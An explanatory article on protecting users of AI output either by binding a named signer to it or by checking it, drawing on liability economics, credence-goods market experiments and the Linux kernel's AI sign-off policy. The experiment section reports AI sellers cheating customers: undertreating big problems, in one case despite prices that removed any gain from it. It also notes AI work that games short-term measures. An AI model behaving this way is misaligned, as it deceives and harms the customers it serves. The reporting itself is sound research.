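# Relying on who vouches for AI work or checking the work itself

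## What it means to vouch for an output and what it means to check it

People who use an AI system's work can protect themselves against its mistakes by having someone answer for the work or by checking whether it is right. Both practices are much older than AI. Someone buying a house may rely on a surveyor's signed report or inspect the roof themselves.

Suppose an AI system has written a thirty-page market report for a manager who must decide by Friday whether to open a branch in another city. The manager can check the report by reading it line by line, looking up the population figures and redoing the sums. Or a colleague who knows the city can vouch for it by signing the last page, and the manager can go straight to the decision. Checking gives the manager evidence about the report itself, while the signature gives evidence about the colleague, who has agreed to face consequences if the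 report is wrong.

Accountability binding means attaching an output to an identifiable party who will bear a consequence if it proves wrong. The term is descriptive and doesn't name a school or established method. The party who vouches is called the signer and may be an organisation. Correctness checking means that a person or machine examines an output's content to find out whether it is right.

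Provenance, the record of where an output came from and what happened to it on the way, is separate from both vouching and checking. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph on running AI systems that write software, describes taking over another contributor's pull request (a proposed change to a software project). The contributor's name stays on the code, and Jarmak becomes answerable for the decision to put it forward. Someone investigating a fault later will want both names, to learn who wrote the code and who decided to put it forward.

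### What a signature needs

A signature protects the manager only if several things are true at once.

- Someone can identify the signer. "The analytics team" on the cover is no use if nobody can say which member approved the report.
- The signer has a defined duty. Confirming that the figures match their sources is one duty and confirming that the recommendation is sound is another. The word "reviewed" could mean either.
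- Errors come to light later, and someone connects them with the signer.
- The consequence is one the signer can bear, whether it is money, a licence, a job or a good name.
- The signer has the time and the skill to do what the signature promises.

Organisations neglect the last condition most easily, because a signature looks the same whether or not the signer could have done the work. Jarmak divides this condition into authority to stop the action, access to the relevant evidence, tools to intervene and time to use them. An engineer may have permission to cancel a software release but lack the records that would show why cancelling is necessary. After an accident, people then blame whoever approved the release or was on call, which gives nobody a way to prevent the next one. One of Jarmak's own systems had a queue in which risky actions were supposed to wait for a person, but an audit found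 that scripts bypassed it when certain components were missing.

Jarmak also relies on the work of the researcher Ben Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions those policies gave them. That conclusion does not necessarily apply to software, where a reviewer can at least see the exact change and run it. Jarmak describes the research on accountability for AI agents as thin, and it includes no estimate of how often software teams hold people responsible for things they could not control.

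### What a check needs

Checking requires a standard of correctness. The population figures in the market report have one and the sums have one. "This city suits us" has one only in part, and perhaps only in five years' time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal for how AI agents should hand work to one another, make this a main axis for sorting tasks. A mathematical proof can come from a party nobody trusts, since the proof itself can settle the matter. Open-ended research calls for a trusted worker or for expensive supervision. (They call this property verifiability. Economists of expert services use the word more narrowly, for a customer's ability to see what the expert did, and a market experiment has set that ability against liability.)

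Checking must also take less effort than redoing the work. Looking up forty figures takes a morning, while researching the city afresh takes a week, and a manager who has to repeat the research has gained little from the AI system. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which machines do most measurable work. It calls the favourable case "easy verification" and gives the examples of protein structures and mathematical proofs, where one can confirm an answer without reconstructing how the machine reached it. The effort required also affects whether people check at all. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when checking was easier or when they had more to lose from a mistake. Explanations from the AI system helped only when they changed the balance between the effort of checking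 and the potential loss.

Adding a second checker helps less when both tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each of two checkers catches 60% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 16% of the errors. If they have the same blind spots, they still miss 40%, and the manager has paid for both. This is a common worry about using one AI model to check another. Catalini and colleagues model it as correlated error, where the share of work that appears verified holds steady while the true quality falls. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for recording which pieces of AI reasoning people have validated. They make the same point about asking a model several times and taking the most common answer, since a mistake learned in training will turn up in every sample. Software tests have the same problem when the system that wrote the code also wrote the tests, because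 both may rest on one misreading of the task.

Tomašev and colleagues list four ways to verify delegated work: inspecting the result directly, hiring an outside auditor, requiring a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly on a given input, or paying several agents to judge the result and rewarding those who side with the majority. The cryptographic proof is the strictest of these, but it shows only that the program ran as written, not that it was the right program for the task. The majority vote is reliable only to the extent that the agents judge independently.

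### When care pays for the signer

Whether the colleague reads the report before signing it depends partly on what they stand to lose. Let c be the cost of taking care, p0 the error rate without care and p1 the error rate with it. If the report contains an error, there is a chance d that someone later finds it and traces it to the signer, who then pays a penalty F. Signing unread brings an expected penalty of p0 × d × F. Signing after a careful reading costs c plus p1 × d × F. Care is at least as cheap as carelessness when

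d × F × (p0 − p1) ≥ c.

Suppose care costs $100 of the colleague's time and cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, and half of all errors are eventually traced. The penalty for a traced error must then be at least $5,000 to make care worth its cost to the colleague. If the company produces ten times as many AI reports, and the people who might notice a mistake have no more hours, the share of errors traced could fall to 5%. The penalty would then have to rise to $50,000, which many signers could not pay.

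The reasoning comes from the economics of law enforcement. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated the number of offences as depending on the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. People who are indifferent to risk respond only to the product of the two. Catching people costs much more than raising a fine, so an authority facing such people could save money by catching very few and punishing them very hard. Becker suggests that this incentive helps explain the harsh sentences and low capture rates in the English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

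The chance of a penalty and its size are not interchangeable for everyone. Becker reports that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and that studies of seven American felonies mostly pointed the same way. In his theory, that pattern implies that offenders like risk. If signers did too, a 5% chance of losing $50,000 would make them less careful than a 50% chance of losing $5,000, even though the expected loss is the same. A cautious professional might well react the other way, and the evidence from felonies doesn't establish how accountants would behave.

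### Signers who cannot pay

The formula also assumes that the signer has F to lose. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly as they would a $30,000 one, since either would take everything they have. So F can never exceed what the signer owns. For a colleague with $30,000 who is traced 5% of the time, the risk of losing everything justifies only $60 worth of care (0.05 × $30,000 × 0.04). Care costs $100, so the colleague signs without reading, and a larger fine would not change that. In this example, no penalty works if d, the chance of being traced, is below about 8%.

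The choice of liability rule can change the threshold. Under strict liability, the signer pays for every traced error. Under a negligence rule, a signer who took proper care owes nothing, which Shavell shows strengthens the incentive to take care. In the running example, the signer now weighs $100 against the whole expected penalty for carelessness, d × F × p0, so the necessary penalty falls from $5,000 to $4,000. This reduction depends on a court being able to tell afterwards whether the colleague read the report.

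A signer who escapes notice and a signer who cannot pay are easy to run together, because both end up careless. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue for keeping them apart. In the formula one is a low d and the other is a ceiling on F. More auditing helps with the former. For the latter Shavell reviews several remedies:

- Compulsory insurance makes the signer pay for the whole expected loss through the premium. If the insurer can observe how careful the signer is, and prices accordingly, care returns to its proper level. If the insurer cannot, a fully insured signer has no reason to take any care.
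- A minimum level of assets keeps out signers with nothing to lose, but it also excludes people who would have been careful and could have covered the expected loss.
- Vicarious liability makes an employer or parent company pay as well, which works to the extent that it has money and can control the signer.
- Direct regulation prescribes the precautions beforehand, and is limited by what the regulator knows.

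Shavell returned to the first two in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) and found the same weak points. Tomašev and colleagues want something close to an asset requirement for AI agents, where an agent taking on a task would first put money into escrow and lose it if the work failed.

Shavell (1983) had earlier asked, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, when society should make people pay for harm afterwards and when it should impose safety rules in advance. He gives four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. The second and third correspond to the ceiling on F and the size of d. A safety rule usually governs conduct rather than the finished product, so it is not quite a correctness check, but it has the same advantage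 of acting before the damage. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone.

### When a check pays for the user

To a manager, a check that costs k and catches a share s of errors is worth s × p × L − k, where p is the error rate and L is the loss from each error that slips through. Suppose 5% of reports contain an error that would cost $10,000. If checking a report costs $200 and catches 60% of these errors, it prevents an average of $300 in losses per report, for a net gain of $100.

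Checks also raise false alarms. Suppose the manager's check wrongly flags 10% of the sound reports, and each wrong flag costs $500 in argument and delay. That reduces the gain by another $47.50 per report, to $52.50. A false-alarm rate of about 21% would eliminate it. Out of 1,000 reports, the check flags 30 of the 50 that are wrong and 95 of the 950 that are right. About three in four flags are therefore mistaken, and people stop reading flags that are usually wrong. In a larger example from Jarmak, an automatic monitor with a false-alarm rate of only 1% produces 10,000 alarms for every million harmless actions.

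Relying on a signer makes sense when the signer can check the work more cheaply or better than the user can, and has a reason to do it. In the two calculations, the colleague's care is itself a check, which costs $100 and removes four-fifths of the errors. The manager's check costs $200 and catches three-fifths, because only the colleague knows the city.

More accurate AI systems make both arrangements harder to sustain for any single output. If only 1% of reports contain an error, the manager's $200 check prevents an average of $60 in losses. If the colleague's care still removes four-fifths of the errors, the penalty needed to induce that care rises from $5,000 to $25,000, even with half of all errors traced. There are fewer mistakes, but those that remain get less attention, which matters if some cost far more than $10,000.

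### Who finds the error later

All of this depends on d. If nobody ever discovers that a report was wrong, d is zero and no penalty, however large, makes care worthwhile. So accountability binding still requires a check, but the check can come later or from someone else. A customer may complain, an auditor or competitor may find the error, or the branch may open and lose money.

The contracts that Tomašev and colleagues propose for AI agents explicitly postpone checking. The parties assume that the work succeeded unless the client challenges it within a fixed period and posts a bond to match the agent's. If the two sides can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses the money. Errors found after the period ends can still damage the agent's reputation score, but the client gets nothing back. The proposal also covers cases where A gives a task to B and B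 gives part of it to C. A holds B responsible for everything, including C's part, and B has to recover its losses from C. A must verify B's own work and confirm that B verified C's.

Delay makes this worse because, in the model of Catalini and colleagues, verifying a task costs more the longer the truth takes to emerge. They doubt that anyone can affordably audit fields such as corporate strategy or venture capital. An expert who signs off on such work is charging mostly for years of exposure to blame. Meanwhile, an AI system can produce work that scores well on short-term measures but fails on what the client cared about. The market report partly has this problem, since a wrong population figure may surface within a week but a poor recommendation may look like bad luck for years.

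Vouching for work can also lead to checking it, because anyone who would be held liable for a failure has a reason to have the work checked. The same model predicts that firms will hire expert reviewers in fields like medicine and finance, where liability is high, and skip them where harm is diffuse and penalties are weak. The model offers no data to support this prediction, but it follows from the same inequality that applies to the colleague. At best, then, a signature is valuable because it led to a check that the manager never sees.

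Binding the signer can also be useful when it doesn't make anyone more careful, because a solvent signer can compensate the person who relied on the work. A company that promises to pay for errors in its AI reports gives the manager a kind of insurance. This protects the manager adequately against a bad investment, but poorly against harm that money can't repair.

### Why the signer is a person or a company

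Most rules on AI-assisted work do not let the AI system sign for it. The fullest reasons come from scientific publishing. *Use of AI by Authors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), says journals should not list chatbots as authors because a chatbot cannot answer for whether the work is accurate, honest and original, as an author must. *Authorship and AI tools*, a position statement from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), adds that AI tools, as "non-legal entities", cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) notes that in most jurisdictions an author must be a legal person. A group of bioethics editors led by Kaebnick (2023) also reports that accountability is the usual argument for the ban. The Linux kernel project similarly bars AI systems from adding the line with which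 a contributor signs off a code change.

These arguments hold even if AI work is good. An AI system might well read the market report more carefully than the colleague would, and so meet the condition about time and skill. But it owns no assets, holds no licence and cannot be sued, so it has nothing to lose and F is zero. A company can serve as a signer, even though it is not a human being, because it has legal personality and money and can change how its staff and software behave after a loss.

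The escrow proposal is a hard case for this reasoning because an AI agent with a deposit has something to forfeit. But the deposit comes from whoever funds the agent, and losing it improves later work only if the funder responds or the agent's conduct changes. So for now a person or company is still vouching for the work, and the deposit guarantees that they can pay.

### Four common practices

Most working arrangements mix the two methods in different amounts. In code review, someone other than the author examines a change before the project accepts it. Under a citation requirement, an AI system must give a source for what it states. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. A signed attestation is a named party's statement about an output, such as who made it or that somebody reviewed it. The cryptographic signature shows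 that nobody has altered the statement since it was signed.

| Practice | Accountability binding | Correctness checking |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Moderate: the record names author and approver, but the penalty is often vague | Moderate to strong: the reviewer can read the exact change and run tests |
| Citation requirement | None, unless a named author also signs | Partial: a reader can compare a sentence with its source |
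| Debate | None: neither debater bears a loss if the judge is misled | Partial: the judge examines the points in dispute |
| Signed attestation | Strong if the signer is known and solvent | Weak: the signature protects the statement, whether or not it is true |

Citations are easy to overrate on this scale. Liu and colleagues point out that retrieving documents lets a reader verify what the sources say, but not how the AI system reasoned from them. Even if every figure in the market report had a correct reference, the recommendation could still be wrong.

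Attestations have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Catalini and colleagues count signatures and tamper-evident logs as ways to make one part of verification easier, establishing which model, tools and people produced an output. These records help an investigator find the signer after something goes wrong, which raises d. The manager can't use them on Friday to tell whether the figures are right.

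## A market experiment that compares liability with verification

The colleague who signs the market report knows the city better than the manager, who doesn't know it at all. Economists call services with this kind of gap credence goods. The buyer can't tell what they needed, even if they can see how things turned out. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, and the usual examples are car repair and medicine. A driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new radiator or only a new gasket.

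Much AI work fits this description. Erlei (2025) points out in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* that people now take medical, legal and financial questions to AI systems whose expertise they can't judge. The manager likewise can't tell whether choosing a city required a ten-minute search or a week of work on local rents.

A seller who knows more than the buyer can cheat in several ways. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, explain them with a leaking radiator:

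- Undertreatment: the mechanic replaces the gasket when the radiator itself is finished, and the leak comes back.
- Overtreatment: the mechanic replaces the radiator when a gasket would have done.
- Overcharging: the mechanic replaces the gasket and bills for a radiator.

An AI service could give a shallow answer to a hard question, run twenty agents on a simple lookup, or bill for more computing than it used. Human experts do such things. In a Swiss study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment.

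### The game

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had people play a game for money, modelled on a mechanic's workshop. Half of the customers have a big problem and half have a small one, and no customer knows which they have. The full treatment solves either problem and costs the seller 6. The small treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only the small problem. The customer gets 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, but pays the seller either way.

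The seller first posts two prices, one for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. The customer sees the prices and decides whether to come in. If the customer stays out, each side gets 1.6. If the customer comes in, the seller learns for certain which problem the customer has, chooses a treatment and charges one of the posted prices.

Two rules can restrain the seller. Under liability, the seller must supply a treatment that solves the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Under verifiability, the customer can see which treatment they received, so the seller must charge the price of that treatment and cannot overcharge.

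### Why either rule should be enough

Suppose that everyone cares only about their own money and that neither rule applies. The seller will always supply the small treatment and charge the higher price. Customers expect this, so a visit is worth 5 to them on average (half of 10), and they come in only if the higher price is 3 or less. At a price of 3, the seller earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 1.6 for doing nothing, so nobody trades.

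With liability alone, the seller still charges the higher price every time but has to solve the problem. The customer gets 10 minus that price and will pay up to 8, since a price of 9 would leave only 1. Sellers have no reason to overtreat, because they can charge the higher price for the cheaper treatment too. Treatment costs the seller 4 on average, so at a price of 8 the seller earns 4 and the customer 2. Every customer trades and gets the right treatment.

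Verifiability alone leads to the same result, though the reason is less obvious. The seller will always supply the treatment with the larger markup, which is the price minus the cost, and customers can work out which one that is from the posted prices. If it is the small treatment, they pay no more than 3 and the seller earns 1. If it is the full treatment, they pay up to 8 and the seller earns 2.

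If the seller posts 6 and 10, the markup is 4 either way, so the seller gains nothing by choosing the wrong treatment. The theory assumes that a seller with nothing to gain is honest. Customers pay 8 on average, have their problem solved, and keep 2. The seller earns 4, more than from any other prices. A selfish seller should therefore choose equal markups, because only they convince customers that the seller gains nothing by cheating.

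### What people did

Dulleck and colleagues ran the game with 936 undergraduates. They switched four features (liability, verifiability, reputation and competition) on or off in every combination, which made sixteen versions. Participants played in groups of four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds and earned about €14 each. In the baseline versions, the computer paired customers and sellers at random each round, and customers could not recognise a seller they had met before.

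| Baseline result | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment of big problems | 53% | ruled out | 60% | ruled out |
| Average customer earnings | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

Efficiency here is the share of the possible gain from trade that people achieved. A correct treatment creates 6 for the pair on average, against 3.2 if both stay out, so the possible gain is 2.8. The pair does much worse when the seller undertreats a customer with a big problem, because the seller spends 2 on a treatment that produces no value.

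Liability performed about as well as the theory predicted. Verifiability made no significant difference to trade or efficiency, although the theory predicted it would work as well as liability. Without liability, customers would have earned more by not trading. They learned this slowly, because those with small problems never experienced undertreatment. After a satisfactory treatment, 57% of customers traded in the next round, compared with 32% after an undertreatment.

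The immediate reason for the failure is that only about 4% of the price pairs sellers posted under verifiability had equal markups. About 95% had a higher markup on the small treatment. The most common pair was 6 and 8, with markups of 4 and 2. Those prices would split the gains evenly between an honest seller and a customer, which may be why sellers chose them, but they also let the seller earn 2 more by undertreating.

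Sellers did not always treat customers honestly even when they posted prices with equal markups. At prices of 4 and 8, sellers gave the full treatment to 38% of the customers who needed only the small one. The seller earns 2 either way, but the customer ends up with 6 after the small treatment and only 2 after the full one. A seller who resents earning a third of what the customer earns can therefore make their earnings equal, at no loss, by giving the full treatment. In a later test that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, fewer than a quarter of sellers had the purely selfish preferences that the standard theory assumes. Some sellers were kinder than the theory assumes. With neither rule in force, 27% of sellers in the 2011 experiment supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

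Equal markups work only if a seller who gains nothing from cheating is honest, so a little spite is enough to make them fail. Liability is more robust because even a spiteful seller has to solve the problem. However, customers paid more under liability, 7.77 on average compared with 7.08 with neither rule.

### Reputation and competition

Reputation, in this experiment, meant that customers could recognise sellers and remember their past dealings with them. With neither rule in place, it raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%. Customers trusted sellers more, but undertreatment did not fall. It was 56% with reputation and 53% without. Public ratings might do more, since customers in the experiment couldn't see how a seller had treated anyone else, but the later studies in the review by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give little reason to expect this.

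With competition, each customer could choose among four sellers. Prices fell by about two points and trade rose under every combination of rules. But with neither liability nor verifiability, where customers could compare sellers' prices but had no way to compare their honesty, undertreatment rose from 53% to 73% and efficiency fell from 18% to 13%.

Verifiability looked more useful when sellers competed. Efficiency was 34% with it and 13% without it, or 46% and 14% when customers could also recognise sellers. This matters for AI services because their sellers compete. Liability still led to far higher efficiency, at 92% under competition and 96% when customers could also recognise sellers.

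### Markets with AI sellers

Erlei put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, into nearly the same game. Four sellers competed for four customers in a single round, and a seller without customers earned nothing. The table gives income as a share of the maximum. A market with no trade scores 0.27 on this scale because customers receive their 1.6 for staying out, so these figures can't be compared with the 2011 percentages.

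| Who traded | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on both sides | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| AI on both sides | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| AI sellers, human customers | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.43 | 0.83–0.84 |
| Sellers could delegate to an AI, its goal hidden | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Sellers could delegate to an AI, its goal disclosed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

When AI agents played both roles, every customer approached a seller when sellers were liable, and none did otherwise. Human customers were more trusting, but less so towards AI sellers. With neither liability nor verification, 66% of them approached human sellers and between 44% and 50% approached AI sellers. Their caution was sensible, because those AI sellers were instructed to care only about their own side's income, and without liability they undertreated every customer with a big problem.

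One version of the AI seller fits the theory especially poorly. Erlei gave the model 300 records from the human markets, and under verifiability it posted prices of 4 and 8, with equal markups. Customers responded as the theory predicts, and 67% entered the market, about as many as with human sellers. The model gave all of them the small treatment, although it gained nothing by doing so.

In the delegated markets, human sellers could hand their pricing and treatment decisions to the AI, and a large majority did. Some could also choose the AI's goal, and a small majority of these chose one that counted the customer's income, either by maximising the total income of seller and customer or by aiming for equal shares. With neither rule in force, these goals helped only when customers could see which goal a seller had chosen. When goals were hidden, 53% of customers picked an AI seller working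 purely for its owner, probably because it was cheaper. Disclosure cut that share to 11% and raised the share picking a total-maximising AI from 20% to 58%. It also raised efficiency from 0.52 to 0.74. Under liability, disclosure made no significant difference.

That is a large effect for a line of text, but customers had unusually good reason to believe that line. The experimenter displayed the seller's actual choice of goal, and sellers didn't know that customers might see it. In an ordinary market, every seller would claim to put the customer's interests first. Erlei accepts this and argues that regulation may be necessary to make such disclosures credible. Somebody would have to check that the AI system runs on the stated goal.

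The problem persisted when Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had a newer model, GPT-5.1, play both roles. In single-round markets with neither liability nor verifiability, trade collapsed unless sellers were instructed to maximise the total income of both sides. Those sellers attracted almost every customer, but their prices were so low that they lost money. With liability, all customers again entered the market. Under verifiability, customers avoided selfish sellers who posted equal markups of 3 and went in large numbers to sellers with no stated goal, whose prices rewarded undertreatment. The customers seem to have considered how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers.

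Erlei and Meub ran a 16-round version of the market without a liability condition. Prices fell and most customers entered the market, but sellers did not become more honest. With neither liability nor verification, and no reputation, AI sellers with a selfish goal or no stated goal undertreated practically every big problem. Human sellers in the corresponding 2011 market did so 73% of the time. Instructing the AI sellers to care about fairness reduced their rate to 2%, and instructing them to maximise total income reduced it to 6%. Customers of selfish sellers still lost out when they could recognise individual sellers. The four customers in such a market earned a combined 55 points over the game, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying out.

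The income figures from these longer games are harder to trust than the undertreatment rates. If sellers undertreat every big problem, a market should produce at most 12 points a round on average. Sellers with no stated goal undertreated 99.8% of big problems, yet their markets produced 14.6 points a round. That can happen only if fewer than half of the customers drew the big problem, so modest differences in efficiency between the versions may be luck. The gap between selfish and considerate sellers is probably too wide to be luck. Averaged over the versions, efficiency was 31% with selfish instructions, 83% with fairness as the goal and 88% with total income as the goal.

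### What the liability rule took for granted

All of these experiments enforced liability perfectly by preventing sellers from choosing the small treatment for a customer with a big problem. Nobody had to notice a failure, prove it in court or collect money from a seller who had gone out of business. The experimenters' software could enforce this rule only with accurate information about what each customer needed. The liability condition therefore included a perfect check of correctness, so its success is as much evidence for checking work as for holding sellers liable.

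Suppose instead that a seller can undertreat, but must supply the full treatment free of charge whenever the customer proves the failure. Treating a big problem honestly costs the seller 6. Undertreating it costs 2, plus another 6 if the customer proves the failure. Undertreating is therefore cheaper whenever customers can prove the failure less than two-thirds of the time. This is the deterrence condition from the previous section, with a saving of 4 and a penalty of 6. A larger penalty would lower that threshold, if the seller could pay it.

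Bad work is often hard to prove. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that some diseases have no sufficient treatment and that recovery is partly luck, so a patient may stay sick even if the doctor did a good job. A repaired car may break down weeks later for an unrelated reason, and a warranty long enough to cover later breakdowns may make the car's owner careless. They conclude that liability might work better in theory than in practice.

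The sellers in the game also always knew the right treatment, so their failures were fraud, which a rule could prevent completely. An AI system that gives a wrong population figure may have no better figure to offer, in which case liability helps only if it leads someone to find the error before the report goes out. Dulleck and colleagues point out that liability can also give a seller who is unsure of the diagnosis a reason to overtreat, because the seller can be sued for doing too little. An AI provider in that position might run every expensive check on every question and charge the customer for it.

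### Seeing the work and knowing it is right

With verifiability, customers in the experiment knew which treatment they had received, but not which one they needed. Dulleck and colleagues compare this to a mechanic leaving the replaced parts in the boot of the car. The driver knows that the mechanic changed the parts, but not whether they were worn out.

The AI equivalent is a log of the pages a system opened and the programs it ran. With such a log, the manager could confirm that the system consulted forty sources and that the bill matches the work. The manager would still have to check the work itself to learn whether the report's figures agree with those sources and whether forty sources were enough. No version of the 2011 game offered customers a check like that before they paid. They could infer an undertreatment from their earnings afterwards, but by then it was too late to refuse it.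 The failure of verifiability is a good reason to doubt that activity logs alone protect buyers, but it can't show that vouching works better than checking, because customers had no way to check the work before paying.

Second opinions are closer to checking the work, since another expert examines the problem itself. The evidence Balafoutas and Kerschbamer collect on them is mixed. In the Swiss dental study, the patient told some dentists that he had posted his X-ray on a website where other dentists give free advice. Of those dentists, 27% recommended unnecessary treatment, compared with 29% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the patient only told them about a check, and they may have doubted that it would have any effect.

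In one laboratory experiment, letting customers buy a second opinion made trade and correct treatment more likely. In another, it reduced overtreatment but raised overall efficiency only when the second opinion was cheap. When it was expensive, search costs offset much of what customers saved by avoiding unnecessary treatment.

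## The Linux kernel's sign-off rule and vouching in open source

The liability rule in the market experiment applied to sellers who charged their customers. Open-source projects, which let anyone read, change and share their code, mostly have no such sellers. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and every Android phone, is free, and its licence disclaims all warranties. If a bad change wipes a company's disks, the person who wrote it normally owes the company nothing. Every change to the kernel must still carry the name of someone who signed a statement about it. In 2026 the kernel's developers wrote down how this rule applies to code from AI systems.

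### What a sign-off certifies

Kernel developers call a proposed change a patch. The contributor ends it with a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives their name and email address. By adding the line they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text that the project adopted in 2004, when the software company SCO was suing IBM for allegedly putting SCO's code into Linux. The signer certifies that at least one of these is true:

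- They wrote the patch, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- They based it on earlier work whose licence, as far as they know, allows them to submit it.
- Someone who had certified it gave them the patch, and they have not changed it.

The signer also agrees that the project may keep and republish the record, including their name, indefinitely.

A contributor can truthfully sign off on a patch that doesn't work, provided they had the right to submit it. A reviewer who adds a separate line, "Reviewed-by", states that they have examined the patch and believe it is sound, but the kernel's definition of the line expressly excludes any guarantee.

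A known bug is easy to trace to its signer because the kernel's history stores the sign-off with the change, and the patch that fixes a bug usually names the change that introduced it. The penalty is informal. Maintainers, the developers in charge of particular parts of the kernel, may take longer over the signer's next patch or stop reading their patches altogether. That would be a serious loss for a professional kernel developer, but would hardly matter to someone who only wanted one accepted patch for a CV.

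### From submission to merging

The kernel's AI policy was submitted as a patch and followed a typical route. Sasha Levin (2025), a kernel developer at Nvidia, sent it to the public mailing list on 13 December 2025 as an addition to the project's README file. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, worried that the material would grow to dominate a file meant for humans, and suggested a separate document. Levin made that change in a second version. Corbet said he would apply it if there were no strong objections, and did so on 6 January 2026.

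Corbet applied the patch by adding it to his collection of documentation changes. The final version has two sign-offs, Levin's and then Corbet's. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what enters its main version, merged the whole collection on 10 February, according to the file's history log. The policy came out with Linux 7.0 that spring.

The two sign-offs record the route the patch took from one person to the next, but they don't show that two people tested it. Maintainers usually judge a patch before they apply it, and others may help. When Christian Brauner (2026) proposed a change to the AI policy in July, three people added "Reviewed-by" lines before Corbet signed. But each release contains well over ten thousand changes, far more than Torvalds could read, so at the last step he relies mostly on the maintainers who send them to him.

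### The argument over AI tools

The dispute began in June 2025, when Levin told a conference that he had used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to generate a kernel patch. This surprised some developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch, as Corbet reported in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (2025). David Alan Gilbert then proposed a "Generated-by" line naming any tool that had produced a patch, including older tools without AI. Levin proposed adding configuration files for coding assistants and crediting them in the existing "Co-developed-by" line. The kernel normally also requires a co-developer's sign-off, but Levin ruled that out for an LLM.

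Several maintainers thought this was the wrong place to start. Vlastimil Babka called Levin's patches "premature" and wanted rules for people before rules for their assistants. David Hildenbrand worried about contributors who couldn't explain their own patches and would paste his questions into the tool that had written the patches. Kees Cook thought a ban would be unrealistic and impossible to enforce, and Mark Brown expected people to use the tools quietly whatever the project decided.

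Levin answered most worries by saying that a human sends and signs the patch. Steve Rostedt suggested documenting that a sign-off also means the signer understands the code and can fix it. This would add a lot to the sign-off, which is a certificate about rights. Corbet doubted that it would reassure maintainers much. A contributor who uses an LLM can't tell any better than a maintainer can whether the model has reproduced somebody's copyrighted code, so the signer would be promising something they couldn't check. Maintainers had also spent years dealing with people who didn't understand their own patches, and a written requirement was unlikely to stop them.

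The kernel news site LWN reported in *Leading items* (2025) on the December 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about thirty senior developers. Levin listed what he thought people agreed on: a human must answer for every patch, patches made without human involvement are unwelcome, maintainers may refuse any machine-generated patch, and contributors should disclose their tools somehow. Rostedt asked what would happen if the kernel accepted a model's code and a court ruled years later that the model infringed copyright. Ted Ts'o replied that developers could already submit code that their employers hadn't cleared, and that this had almost never caused trouble.

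Torvalds said that contributors could disclose AI use in the patch description without adding a special line. Ts'o pointed out that some people would lie. Levin said that the models, at least, would follow a disclosure rule if they found it in the documentation. Dan Williams proposed requiring every patch description to mention leprechauns. After the meeting, Levin planned to write a rule but not try to enforce it.

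The sharpest exchange came in January 2026, over a companion document on tool-generated content. Lorenzo Stoakes objected to treating LLMs as "just another tool" because he thought this implied that the kernel was immune to a flood of careless AI patches. Torvalds (2026) replied that people who send such patches will never label them, so documentation can't keep the patches out. "The documentation is for good actors," he wrote. He wanted the text to call AI just a tool so that it would not take sides on whether AI would ruin or revolutionise software engineering.

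Torvalds was right that a label can't filter out people who refuse to use it, but Stoakes was worried about volume, and calling an LLM a tool doesn't address that. According to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* (2026), the companion document does address volume, explaining that tools increase the number of contributions while reviewers' time stays scarce.

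### The policy and its vanishing tag

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, as of early November 2026, prohibits AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. The duty to review goes beyond the DCO, which covers only rights. The policy has no procedure for confirming that the review took place.

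The rule on disclosure changed twice within a year.

| Version | What a contributor was asked to add |
|---|---|
| Linux 7.0, spring 2026 | An "Assisted-by" line naming the AI agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools |
| August 2026 | "Assisted-by: LLM", plus any specialised analysis tools |
| Early November 2026 | No such line |

The Linux kernel documentation originally gave Claude 3 Opus as its example of a model. Brauner's July patch removed the names on the grounds that they gave software companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. By August, the documentation contained the shorter form.

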